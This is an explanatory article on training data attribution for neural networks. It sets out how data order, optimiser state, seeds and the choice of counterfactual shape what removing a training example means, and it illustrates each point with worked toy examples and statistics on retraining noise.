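# What it means to remove a training example when the order of training matters

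## How a training run depends on its data and their order

Data attribution is machine-learning research that estimates how much particular training examples affected a trained model's behaviour. Its central question is how the model would differ if an example had been absent from training. Researchers ask this to find mislabelled examples, debug a model's errors and choose better data. The answers also bear on copyright disputes and on schemes that would pay people for the data they supply.

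For some simple statistical models, removing a training example has a single meaning, because the dataset alone determines the fitted model. A neural network is trained through a long series of small adjustments, each based on a handful of examples and each starting where the previous one stopped. The final network depends on which examples were in the data and when training used them, so it is not obvious which alternative training run "without this example" refers to.

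### One run, step by step

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. At the start of training they usually have random values. The training program then takes a batch, a small group of examples, and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on them. (A language model has a high loss when it gave the word that actually came next a low probability.) Next the program computes the gradient, which lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Finally it moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Writing θₜ for the parameters at step t and gₜ for the gradient on that step's batch, the update is

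θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ gₜ(θₜ)

where ηₜ is the learning rate, which scales the size of the move. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, "stochastic" because chance decides which examples land in which batch.

The program evaluates each gradient at the current parameters, the θₜ inside the brackets, which depend on every earlier batch. Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025), in *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, write each step as a map T from old parameters to new ones. A run of n steps is then the chain Tₙ…T₂T₁ applied to the starting point, and swapping two of the maps generally changes the result. A run's trajectory is the sequence of parameter values it passes through.

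Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained copies of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Each run makes exactly one pass through the data in 9,536 steps, with 256 rows of 1,024 tokens in each batch. The learning rate climbs to its peak over the first 200 steps, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak, so the model trains on a row near the end at about a tenth of the learning rate used for a row at step 200. The seed, a number that fixes a run's random choices, determines both the initial parameters and the order of the data. Running the same seed on the same data twice gives the same model bit for bit if the computation is deterministic, as Speck and Shepard made sure it was.

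Training on the same dataset with a different random seed produces a different model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the dataset as determining a distribution over possible models, from which each training run draws one at random.

Few large runs use plain SGD. Speck and Shepard used AdamW, a common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates). AdamW computes each update from running averages of past gradients and of their squares, which are called the optimiser's state. Each batch's gradient stays in these averages and continues to affect the parameters for some steps afterwards, so resuming a run exactly requires a saved copy of the optimiser's state as well as the parameters.

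An epoch is one pass through the dataset. Pretraining of large language models often lasts a single epoch, but *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studies the case where text is scarce and training repeats it. Its default procedure reshuffles the sequences at every epoch, so an example is used at several steps, each time at a different place in the order. Each use is an occurrence of the example.

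*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes language-model training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective and each starting from the parameters produced by the previous phase. Usually, a huge and varied corpus comes first, then a smaller and more specialised one (mid-training), then a much smaller target dataset. The Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) went through 1.26 trillion tokens of mid-training, starting from the last pretraining checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), with the learning rate falling to zero only in the final part. Recipes vary a good deal. For most of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), pretraining stops with the learning rate still at its peak, and the developers then average the last several checkpoints, which can produce parameters that the run itself never reached.

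### A toy run

Real training runs are too large to follow by hand, so this section uses a small one. The model has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0. Each training example is a number z, and its loss is half the squared distance between θ and z, ½(θ − z)², so the gradient is θ − z. The learning rate is 0.5 throughout. There are three examples, A = 4, B = 0 and C = 2, and the run uses each once, in that order, one per batch.

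| Step | Example | θ before | Gradient | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 4 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | B = 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | C = 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |

Each step moves the parameter halfway to the current example, which halves the contribution of every earlier example. For the order A, B, C, the final value is A/8 + B/4 + C/2, or 1.5. The last number counts four times as much as the first. Across the six possible orders of the same three numbers, the final value ranges from 1 (A, C, B) to 2.5 (B, C, A).

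A training example's effect is measured through the model's behaviour on a particular test input, called the query. The measurement is usually the loss. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, define the leave-one-out effect of a training example as the measurement on the query for the model trained without the example, minus the same measurement for the model trained with it. If the measurement is the loss, a positive value means the example helped, because the loss is higher without it. (Some papers subtract the other way round.) This definition leaves open how to train without the example, and even in three steps there is more than one way to train without A.

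### When order drops out, and when it does not

Much of the classical theory avoids this difficulty by assuming permutation invariance, which means that reordering the dataset leaves the trained model unchanged. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that the assumption holds when the loss is strongly convex and training runs to convergence. A strongly convex loss curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount, so its surface is a bowl with one lowest point. The total loss is a sum over the examples, so reordering them does not change the bowl. An algorithm that reaches the lowest point therefore produces the same model regardless of the order.

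Both conditions are needed. The toy loss is strongly convex, with its minimum at 2, the mean of the three examples, yet the run ends at 1.5 because it stops early. More passes would not bring it to 2. If the run repeats A, B, C indefinitely at a learning rate of 0.5, the value at the end of each pass approaches 1.71; repeating C, B, A gives 2.57. Dherin and colleagues review the general result that SGD with a constant learning rate does not normally settle on a point, even for strongly convex losses, and needs a decaying schedule to do so. In the toy run, successive learning rates of 1, ½ and ⅓ would produce exactly 2 in all six orders.

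Neural networks meet neither condition. Their loss surfaces are non-convex, with many low regions, and the early steps of training can determine which region a run ends up in. Training for large language models also often goes through the data only once and stops well short of any minimum.

How much the order matters is partly a question of calculus. Take two SGD steps from the same starting point, on A then B or on B then A. To a first approximation both routes add up the same two gradients. The difference comes from the second gradient, which the program evaluates at a point that the first step has already shifted. Expanding this gives

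θ(A then B) − θ(B then A) ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where g is an example's gradient at the starting point and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this and identifies the term as the leading cause of order dependence for plain gradient steps. In the toy run every Hessian is 1, and the formula gives 0.25 × (−4 − 0) = −1. That is right: A then B ends at 1, and B then A at 2.

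Order matters more when the optimiser keeps state. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that with momentum or AdamW, the effect of reordering over a short window of steps is generally proportional to η itself, which is much larger than η² because η is small in practice. An early gradient has more steps in which to act through the running average than a late one. In a window of 16 steps with a typical AdamW setting, the weight that a gradient carries at the end of the window falls from 0.815 for the first position to 0.100 for the last. The rest of a late gradient's effect arrives after the window closes, so these figures describe the window and not a whole run. Sweeney also fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate, the difference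 between the mixtures was small compared with the noise from shuffling, and its sign changed in 43.7% of comparisons.

Evidence from whole pretraining runs is more mixed. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares models from Pythia, a family of open language models, trained on the same sequences in random order and in three orders sorted by linguistic difficulty. All of them passed through the same broad phases, and the differences in stability were smaller for larger models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), also on Pythia, finds that the kinds of text that contribute most and least are largely stable across seeds, with weak evidence that data order adds somewhat more variation than initialisation. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) reports a network that reached 99.5% test accuracy on a modular-arithmetic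 task when the examples came in the same order every epoch, but 0.30% when he reshuffled them. This is a preprint by an independent researcher on an artificial task, and repeating a fixed order over hundreds of epochs is very different from making one pass through web text. Still, the result suggests that the effects of order are not guaranteed to be small in general.

### Influence functions

The best-known shortcut to the leave-one-out effect belongs to the world in which order drops out. An influence function estimates what removing an example would do, using only the finished model. The derivation starts from θ*, the parameters at the bottom of the bowl for N training examples. Give one example z a weight of 1 + ε in the loss, and ask how the bottom moves as ε moves away from 0. Calculus gives the rate of movement at ε = 0, and extending that straight line to ε = −1, where the example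 has no weight left, gives

θ*(without z) − θ* ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here ∇L(z, θ*) is the gradient of the example's loss, which describes how hard the example pulls on the parameters, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns a pull into a displacement: where the bowl is steep the bottom barely shifts, and where it is shallow the bottom shifts a long way. A further multiplication by the gradient of the query measurement f translates the displacement into a change on the query q, and the influence score is

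score(q, z) = ∇f(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Dividing the score by N gives the predicted leave-one-out effect.

The toy loss illustrates the formula, provided that training reaches the minimum at 2. For example B, the gradient there is 2 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing B would move the minimum up by ⅔. It actually moves up by 1, to 3, the mean of the other two examples. The linear estimate is too low because B is a third of the data, so removing it is a large change. For this loss, the exact answer has N − 1 where the formula has N, a negligible difference with a million examples.

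The formula depends only on the example, the query and the final state, not on the training step. As Wang and colleagues point out, it must therefore give two identical copies of an example the same score wherever they appeared in training. That is correct for a model at the minimum of a convex loss, but in the toy run an example's actual effect differs by a factor of four between the first position and the last. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that the efficient and accurate formula for convex problems is not available in deep learning. Practitioners still use it, substituting the network's final parameters for θ*, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes, which leaves open what the result estimates.

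### Scoring predictions of removal

Testing an attribution method requires removing data, retraining the model and comparing the result with the method's prediction. For large models, doing this one example at a time takes too much compute. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests predictions on random subsets of the training data instead and has become a standard measure.

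The evaluator first draws many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. The method's prediction for each subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. The evaluator then trains a model on each subset, measures the model's output on the query, and checks how well the predictions rank the subsets by that output. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each between 5 and 100 times with different random choices, averaging the results, so a single evaluation could take up to 10,000 training runs.

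Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two lists of values agree in order. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks of the values in each list. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means exact reversal. For example, if a method predicts losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10 for four subsets, and the retrained models have losses of 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.90, the predicted ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4. Only the middle two subsets are in the wrong order, and the correlation is 0.8. The LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries.

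In that example the predictions are much too large, but this does not lower the method's score. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a rank correlation stays the same under any transformation that preserves order, so it does not measure whether predicted changes have the right size. A method with a high LDS may be good at ranking which data matter more but useless for predicting how much worse the model would get without them.

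Random variation between runs also lowers the score, however good the method is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculate the size of this effect for the Pearson version of the score in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. If λ is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, averaging over R seeds gives the true correlation multiplied by 1/√(1 + λ/R). They measured a median λ of 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With five seeds per subset, a flawless method would score about 0.77 on the first task and 0.96 on the second, so raw scores from the two tasks shouldn't be compared directly. Using few subsets also biases the score. Both errors can be corrected, and on the image task, corrected scores from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected scores from 96.

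The LDS also assumes a particular kind of removal. Its target is the average result, over many seeds, of training from scratch on a dataset with a sizeable random part missing. A method could therefore predict perfectly what one example did at one step of one recorded run and still get a mediocre score.

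## What has to be decided before an example can be removed

The table below shows five ways to do the toy run without A. Each arrow is one training step, which moves the model halfway to the current example.

| Treatment of A | Final θ with A | Final θ without A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip A's step in the order A, B, C | 0 → 2 → 1 → 1.5 | 0 → 0 → 1 | −0.5 |
| Put an example of value 2 in A's place | 0 → 2 → 1 → 1.5 | 0 → 1 → 0.5 → 1.25 | −0.25 |
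| Skip A's step in the order B, C, A | 0 → 0 → 1 → 2.5 | 0 → 0 → 1 | −1.5 |
| Leave A out and average over all orders | (1.5 + 1 + 2 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 2.25)/6 = 1.75 | (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 | −1 |
| Leave A out and train to the minimum | (4 + 0 + 2)/3 = 2 | (0 + 2)/2 = 1 | −1 |

Skipping A has three times the effect when A came last, because no later step has reduced its contribution. The two results of −1 agree by coincidence, since leaving out B instead would raise the average over orders by 0.5 and the minimum by 1.

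The figures in the table differ even though each is exact. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, call this specification mismatch, meaning that two methods give different answers because they estimate the effects of different alternative training runs. They distinguish it from approximation error, where a method estimates a well-defined quantity inaccurately. Attribution methods often rank the same examples differently. Li and colleagues argue that mismatch is a more fundamental cause of this than approximation error, which researchers commonly blame, and that nobody can tell how accurate a method is until the quantity it is meant to estimate has been stated.

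*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) divides the target of an attribution into three independent parts. The unit is what the experimenter alters, such as an item in the dataset or one occurrence of it. The "future semantics" specify what happens to the data that come after the alteration. The target functional is the quantity measured, such as the behaviour of the final model or of an intermediate checkpoint. For a network trained on ordered batches, specifying the future semantics means choosing where to start the rerun without the example, what to put in the example's place, which settings and random choices to carry over, and whether later data may change in response.

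### One use, every use or every copy

Removing an item is the same as removing one occurrence of it if training makes a single pass through data without duplicates, but not if the item is repeated. Suppose the toy run goes through A, B, C twice, which takes the parameter to 1.6875. Skipping A only in the first pass lowers the final value by 0.0625, skipping it only in the second pass lowers it by 0.3125, and skipping it both times lowers it by 0.4375. The two separate effects add up to 0.375, not 0.4375, so summing over occurrences does not in general give the effect of removing the item.

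Published definitions differ on whether removing an example means removing one use of it or all of them. Wang and colleagues remove an example from one training step. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) similarly removes one sample from one batch in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the rewards its own actions bring. *MAGIC* instead gives each item in the dataset a weight that multiplies the item's gradient at every step that uses it, so a weight of 0 removes all the item's occurrences together.

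Copies raise a harder problem, because deleting one copy of a news story from a web corpus leaves the others, and a model trained on the rest may learn the story just as well. A tiny leave-one-out effect can therefore mean either that the content is unimportant or that it appears in many other examples. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an early training text about quantum computing has less effect on the final model if later batches contain similar texts from which the model could learn the same concepts. One of the passages that Speck and Shepard inserted into training is about Jimmie Nicol, whose name also occurs four times in the training corpus. The models in their comparison runs were trained without the passage but could still learn something about him.

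To measure dependence on the content, an experimenter has to remove the copies together. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution for a subset of the data. It notes that many practical methods score a subset by adding up its members' scores, which ignores interactions between examples and can over-count near-duplicates. Adding scores can also under-count duplicates. If the toy dataset has a second copy of A, training to the minimum gives 2.5. Removing one copy lowers this result by 0.5, but removing both lowers it by 1.5, more than twice as much.

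What counts as a copy also depends on why the example is being removed. In a dispute over one author's text, it may be enough to count word-for-word duplicates. If the question is how the model came to know a fact, paraphrases and translations that state the fact count too.

### Where the rerun begins

Removing one occurrence of an example cannot affect training before the step that used it, so an experimenter can load a checkpoint saved just before that step, including the optimiser's state, and skip the example there. In deterministic runs like those of Speck and Shepard, this gives the same result as rerunning training from initialisation with the same seed. They checked that the weights matched exactly at step 199, one step before their intervention, even on different machines. To remove every occurrence, the experimenter has to start from a checkpoint saved before the first one.

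A rerun can also start at the boundary between two training stages. In the GPT-2 experiments of Vary and colleagues, every run starts from the same pretrained checkpoint and fine-tunes it on a different subset of Wikipedia text. The seed controls only the data order and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training). Such reruns take much less compute than repeating pretraining, but they change only the fine-tuning data. If the pretraining data contained the same text, its effect on the checkpoint remains.

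Adjusting the finished model takes the least computation, but the adjustment still has to be chosen. Li and colleagues compared two ways of giving an example extra weight in a finished classifier of clothing images. One takes a single gradient step on the example. The other, an influence function, calculates where the minimum of the loss would move if the example counted slightly more. The classifier was simple enough for its loss to have exactly one minimum, which let them compute reference values accurately. Even so, the two methods' rankings of the training examples were nearly uncorrelated.

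### What fills the gap

Each batch in the toy run contains one example, so removing A leaves an empty batch and the step disappears. In a real batch, other examples remain, and the experimenter has to decide how much weight to give them. Suppose A and C had shared the first batch, with θ at 0 and gradients of −4 and −2. The average gradient is −3, which moves the parameter to 1.5. If the experimenter removes A but still divides by the old batch size of 2, the gradient is −1 and the parameter moves to 0.5. Dividing by the new size of 1 instead doubles the weight of C, so the gradient is −2 and the parameter moves to 1.

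Wang and colleagues write each update as a sum of gradients, so removing one leaves the others unchanged. Many training programs average the gradients instead. *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes a way to store gradients compactly for attribution, includes an experiment that deletes an example from its original batch of 8 and leaves the later batches in place. If the program then averages over the remaining 7, each counts 14% more at that step. In a batch of 256, the increase would be only 0.4%, but it would apply to 255 examples. For any batch size, dividing by the smaller number is equivalent to replacing the missing example's gradient with the average gradient of the remaining examples.

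Replacement can also be deliberate. Speck and Shepard replaced one row in a batch of 256 with another of the same length. The new row had 1,024 tokens, made up of a 194-token passage inside fixed text. Comparing a run with this row to a run with the original row would measure the effect of changing the whole row, so to isolate the passage they compared runs whose rows differed only in those 194 tokens. Such an experiment measures the difference between two examples, so its result depends on the substitute as much as on the original. In the toy run, replacing A with another example of value 4 would change nothing, although skipping A changes the result by −0.5.

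Another option is to close the gap by moving every later example forward. *LoRIF* does this in a larger experiment that removes between 128 and 58,146 of 232,585 blocks of text. It filters the chosen blocks out of each epoch's order without reshuffling the rest. Because the number of epochs is fixed at three, removing a quarter of the data also shortens training by about a quarter, so the result combines the effects of missing data and less training.

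If the run has to stay the same length, a new example must be added somewhere. Suppose the new example in the toy run is D = 2. Putting D in A's place changes the final parameter by −0.25, as in the table. If B and C move forward and D comes last, the run goes 0 → 0 → 1 → 1.5 and the final parameter does not change, even though the dataset is the same in both cases. Moving later examples forward also changes the batches in a large run. If Speck and Shepard had closed the gap this way, each of the 9,335 later batches would have lost one row to the batch before it and gained one from the batch after it.

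Some methods avoid the gap by slightly changing an example's weight instead of removing it. This makes the calculus easier, but it is a different experiment. In the same clothing classifier, Li and colleagues found that removing examples and giving them more weight produced different exact rankings, and that the size of the difference depended on how much weight they added.

### What stays the same

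A comparison is easiest to interpret when the runs with and without the example share every other choice. Reusing the seed does not guarantee this, because a shuffling routine that receives 999 items instead of 1,000 will usually put them in a quite different order. To preserve the order, the experimenter has to save the original sequence and delete the example from it, as *LoRIF* does.

If the program computes the learning-rate schedule from the total number of steps, a shorter run has a different learning rate at almost every step. The optimiser also determines whether an empty batch has the same effect as a skipped step. Under plain SGD, it does. Under AdamW, a step with zero gradient still moves the parameters, because the running averages contain earlier gradients, and it also decays those averages, whereas skipping the step leaves the parameters and the averages unchanged.

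Holding the order fixed gives a result about one particular run, which *MAGIC* calls single-model attribution. If the question is about the training procedure in general, the experimenter averages over seeds, but fixing the order within each comparison is still useful because it reduces noise. Across the six orders of the toy run, skipping A changes the final value by between −0.5 and −1.75. Comparing a random order of all three examples with an independent random order of B and C gives differences between 0 and −2. Both approaches give −1 on average.

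The use of shared seeds varies even within one paper. Vary and colleagues share each seed across all data subsets in their GPT-2 experiments but draw independent seeds for every subset in an image task and another language task. *LoRIF* pairs runs by seed in its batch-size-8 experiment. For each of 50 seeds, it trains one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models that each omit a different sequence, so measuring the average effects of 50 examples takes 2,550 runs.

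### Whether later data may respond

Everything so far assumes that the later training data don't depend on the model. In some kinds of training they do, because the model's behaviour determines what it learns from next. Rege illustrates this with a two-step bandit, in which a learner chooses between two options, called arms, and becomes more likely to choose an arm that gives a reward. The learner starts with a ¼ chance of choosing arm 1, chooses it and receives a reward, which raises the chance to ½. If that first update is suppressed, the chance stays at ¼. Replay then gives the altered learner the second choice and reward exactly as recorded. Recollection lets the learner make the second choice again, and it now picks arm 1 half as often. The two methods can give effects of opposite sign. Rege's update rule divides each step by the probability of the chosen arm, so a reward from an unlikely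 arm has a larger effect. Suppose both arms always reward the learner and the second learning rate is 2. Under replay, suppressing the first update raises the final chance of choosing arm 1, from 0.982 to 0.999 if the recorded second choice was arm 1 and from 0.018 to 0.023 if it was the other arm. Under recollection, suppressing it lowers the expected final chance from 0.5 to 0.27, because the altered learner picks the other arm three times in four.

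This gap between recollection and replay disappears when the dataset is fixed. Each batch then comes from a list that does not depend on the model's parameters, so the altered model receives the same data as the original. If the later order is still random, recollection gives the average of the replay results over the possible orders. Once the order is recorded, recollection and replay give the same result. Ordinary pretraining on a stored corpus uses a fixed dataset, but reinforcement learning on a language model's own outputs does not.

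The gap may often be small in practice. Rege proves that it shrinks with the square of the learning rate when learning rates are small and no choice is close to certain. Liu and colleagues, whose definition lets later data change, split their estimate into an effect through the parameters and an effect through newly collected data. Dropping the second part lowered the LDS from 0.192 to 0.191 on one simulated-robot task and left it at 0.218 on another. These tests covered only two consecutive rounds of data collection, which left little time for the data to diverge.

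### When to measure, and what

The effect of removing an example can fade or even change sign as training continues. In the toy run, skipping A lowers the parameter by 2 immediately afterwards, by 1 after the next step, and by 0.5 at the end. Speck and Shepard saw a similar decline in a real network. Fifty steps after their intervention, models that had trained on a passage predicted it better than models that had trained on a different passage in the same place. The differences in loss were 0.039 and 0.044 for the two passages tested, with the same sign for all eight seeds. At the final step, they could not detect a difference for either passage. The experiment could only have detected final differences of about 0.025 and 0.079 or more, so a small lasting effect remains possible. Still, someone who measured only at the end might conclude that the model had never learned the passage.

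In a simulated lunar-landing task, Liu and colleagues found that some samples that steadied the lander looked harmful when their effect was measured soon after use, but helped over more rounds of training. The effect measured at an intermediate checkpoint can therefore have the opposite sign from the final effect.

Whether an example helped or did harm also depends on the query. Skipping A in the order A, B, C lowers the toy model's final parameter from 1.5 to 1. This raises the loss on a query of value 2 from 0.125 to 0.5, so A helped on that query, but it lowers the loss on a query of value 0 from 1.125 to 0.5, so A did harm there.

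Even for one query, there are several things to measure. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on science questions after giving some training examples wrong answers and others mismatched explanations. They then tried to find the corrupted examples with several attribution methods, scoring each by area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect detection. On the wrong-answer examples, the methods scored 0.64 to 0.94 when they measured the model's preference for the specified answer, but 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured the loss on the explanation. On the mismatched explanations, measuring the explanation loss worked better. One method scored 0.596 with that loss and 0.242 with the margin between the answer and its strongest competitor. The loss over the whole response is a common default, but it can hide a change in the one token that matters.

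### Definitions and their questions

The following definitions recur in attribution research, and each can be combined with any choice of query and time of measurement.

| Definition of "without the example" | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Skip one occurrence in a recorded run and replay the rest | What did this use of the example do to this model? |
| Drop every occurrence, keeping the initialisation and the order | How would this model differ if the item had never been in its data? |
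| Drop the item together with its near-copies | How much does the model depend on this content, wherever it came from? |
| Put another example in its place | What difference did it make to train on this example instead of that one? |
| Retrain from scratch without the item and average over seeds | How does the item affect the models that this training procedure produces on average? |
| Rerun one stage from a saved checkpoint without the item | What did the item add in this stage, given all the earlier training? |
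| Find the minimum of the loss without the item | Where would a fully converged model settle? |
| Suppress one update and let the altered learner collect new data | How would the rest of the learning process have gone without this update? |

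## Retraining from scratch, on average and for one fixed run

Retraining from scratch without an example leaves one choice open, which is whether the new run has to repeat the old run's random choices. Write f(D, s) for the measurement on the query after training on dataset D with seed s. Let D∖z be the dataset without the example z. The fixed-run effect uses the same seed on both sides:

fixed-run effect = f(D∖z, s) − f(D, s)

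The expected effect averages each side over all the seeds that the training procedure might draw, which the symbol E denotes:

expected effect = E[f(D∖z, s)] − E[f(D, s)]

The fixed-run effect describes one model, while the expected effect describes a learning algorithm, the whole procedure that turns a dataset into a model. In the toy run, A's fixed-run effect on the final parameter is −0.5 in the order A, B, C, and its expected effect is −1. Both effects are defined by removing every use of the example, unlike trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) defines as excluding it from the update at a single step.

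### Error that no method can remove

Suppose a method predicts a value f̂ for the measurement after training on some altered dataset, and an evaluator compares it with the result f of actually training on that dataset. *MAGIC* splits the average squared error, taken over seeds, into two terms:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The term (f̂ − E[f])² is the reducible error, which is zero if the method predicts the average outcome exactly. The other term, which *MAGIC* calls irreducible, is the variance of the outcome across seeds. It doesn't contain f̂, so improving the method can't lower it.

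Without A, the toy run ends at 1 for the order B, C and at 0.5 for the order C, B. If the order is unknown, the best prediction is 0.75, which is wrong by 0.25 either way and has an average squared error of 0.0625, all of it irreducible. A method that predicts 1 adds another 0.0625 of reducible error.

If the evaluator fixes the order as B, C, the outcome is always 1 and a prediction of 1 has no error. Once the initialisation, the order and every other random choice are fixed, the dataset determines the model, so f no longer varies and the irreducible term vanishes. *MAGIC* defines single-model attribution as prediction under these conditions. Outcomes still vary between orders, but the method can now use the order chosen. This sets a higher standard, because the method has to predict the effect of the removal in that particular order rather than the average effect.

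### Effects smaller than the noise

In a large dataset, one example usually has a small effect. The influence-function estimate of this effect, for instance, divides by the number of examples. Differences between seeds need not shrink in the same way as the dataset grows, so comparing one model trained with the example to one trained without it, on a different seed, will mostly measure the difference between the seeds.

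Standard statistics gives the number of runs needed. Suppose the experimenter trains n models with the example and n without it, all on independent seeds. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measurement across seeds, the same in both groups, and let δ be the true expected effect. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level reports an effect only if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to detect a real effect 80% of the time, δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. So δ has to equal 2.8σ√(2/n), which gives

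n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

If the noise is as large as the effect, 16 runs per group are enough to show that the effect is not zero. If the noise is ten times the effect, this takes about 1,600 runs per group, or 3,200 in all. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 10% of its size takes 200(σ/δ)² runs per group, which is 20,000 per group when the noise is ten times the effect. Someone who tests many examples can reuse the runs on the full dataset but needs a new group of runs for each example removed.

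Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this noise in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They call their approach Bayesian because they treat models trained with different random choices as samples from a probability distribution over parameters given the data, so the leave-one-out effect is also a random variable. They trained small image classifiers on 150 images of handwritten digits or 500 small photographs, then retrained them with single images left out. For each dataset they made ten runs and kept the last five checkpoints of each, which gave 50 models with the image and 50 without.

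They then computed a p-value for every pair of training and test images, which is the probability of a difference that large if the true effect were zero. When the runs had different initialisations, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When the runs shared one initialisation and differed only in shuffling, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that initialisation causes more of the noise than batch composition. More complex models were also noisier. On the digits, with a shared initialisation, adding a third layer raised the average from 0.025 to 0.370. In the same setting, a vision transformer with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network reached 0.786.

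These p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as probabilities. In a conventional test the average would be about 0.5 even if no image had any effect, so averages of 0.692 and 0.786 suggest that this test is unusually cautious. By the formula above, ten runs can reliably detect only effects larger than about 1.25σ, and checkpoints from the same run are too alike to count as five separate runs. A high p-value therefore means that the experiment could not separate the effect from the noise. Nguyen and colleagues did find some pairs with consistent effects, and they recommend trusting attribution only for those. But which pairs qualify depends partly on how many models the experimenter can train.

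Mlodozeniec and colleagues later tried many more runs, training a small network to predict the strength of concrete with 500 seeds on the full data and 500 more for each of four examples left out. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was close to 0 for individual runs but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". The result is encouraging but weak evidence, since the averages cover only four removed examples and one query. With four points, a correlation of 0.9 or stronger in either direction occurs by chance about one time in ten.

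### When sharing a seed reduces the noise

The calculation above assumed independent seeds. If the experimenter instead uses each seed twice, once with the example and once without, part of the noise is common to both runs and cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Let ρ be the correlation between the two results across seeds. The variance of the difference within a pair is 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for independent runs, so the number of pairs needed is

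n ≈ 16 (1 − ρ)(σ/δ)²

With noise ten times the effect and a correlation of 0.99, about 16 pairs of runs with shared seeds give the same precision as 1,600 pairs with independent seeds. With a correlation of 0, sharing seeds doesn't reduce the number of pairs needed, and a negative correlation would increase it. The toy run falls between the first two cases. Comparing independent random orders gives a difference with a variance of 0.354, and keeping B and C in the same order lowers this to 0.229, so the same precision takes about a third fewer runs.

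The correlation is high if the two runs stay close. This requires the same initialisation, the same batches apart from the missing example, and a training process that does not amplify small differences. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out two ways the runs can diverge. Removing an example can shift the later batches, unless the experimenter deletes it from its original batch and leaves the other batches unchanged. Training can also be chaotic, so that a small early change sends the parameters to a different region even when all the later batches match.

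In the concrete experiment, the models trained with and without each example had independent seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues take the experiment's success as evidence that good leave-one-out scores don't require matched runs. That is correct for the average, which is the same whether or not the runs share seeds, but the experiment doesn't show how many fewer runs would have been needed with matching.

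If the computation is deterministic, each pair of runs with a shared seed gives the exact fixed-run effect for that seed, with no sampling error. The variance between pairs is then real variation in how the removal affects different runs. One pair is therefore enough to measure the effect on one model, but estimating the algorithm's average effect takes many pairs.

### Changes in the spread of outcomes

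An average is only one summary of what training might produce. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define distributional training data attribution as the task of predicting how the whole distribution of trained models, or of measurements on them, changes with the dataset. An example's distributional influence is the difference between the distributions with and without it, under a chosen measure. They consider the change in mean, the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the outcomes of one distribution have to move to match those of the other. For single numbers, this distance is the root-mean-square gap between the two sets of outcomes when each is sorted and they are paired in order.

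The table shows all of these for the final parameter of the toy run, over every possible order.

| Example removed | Mean | Standard deviation | Wasserstein distance from the full-data outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 0.54 | 0 |
| A = 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| B = 0 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| C = 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

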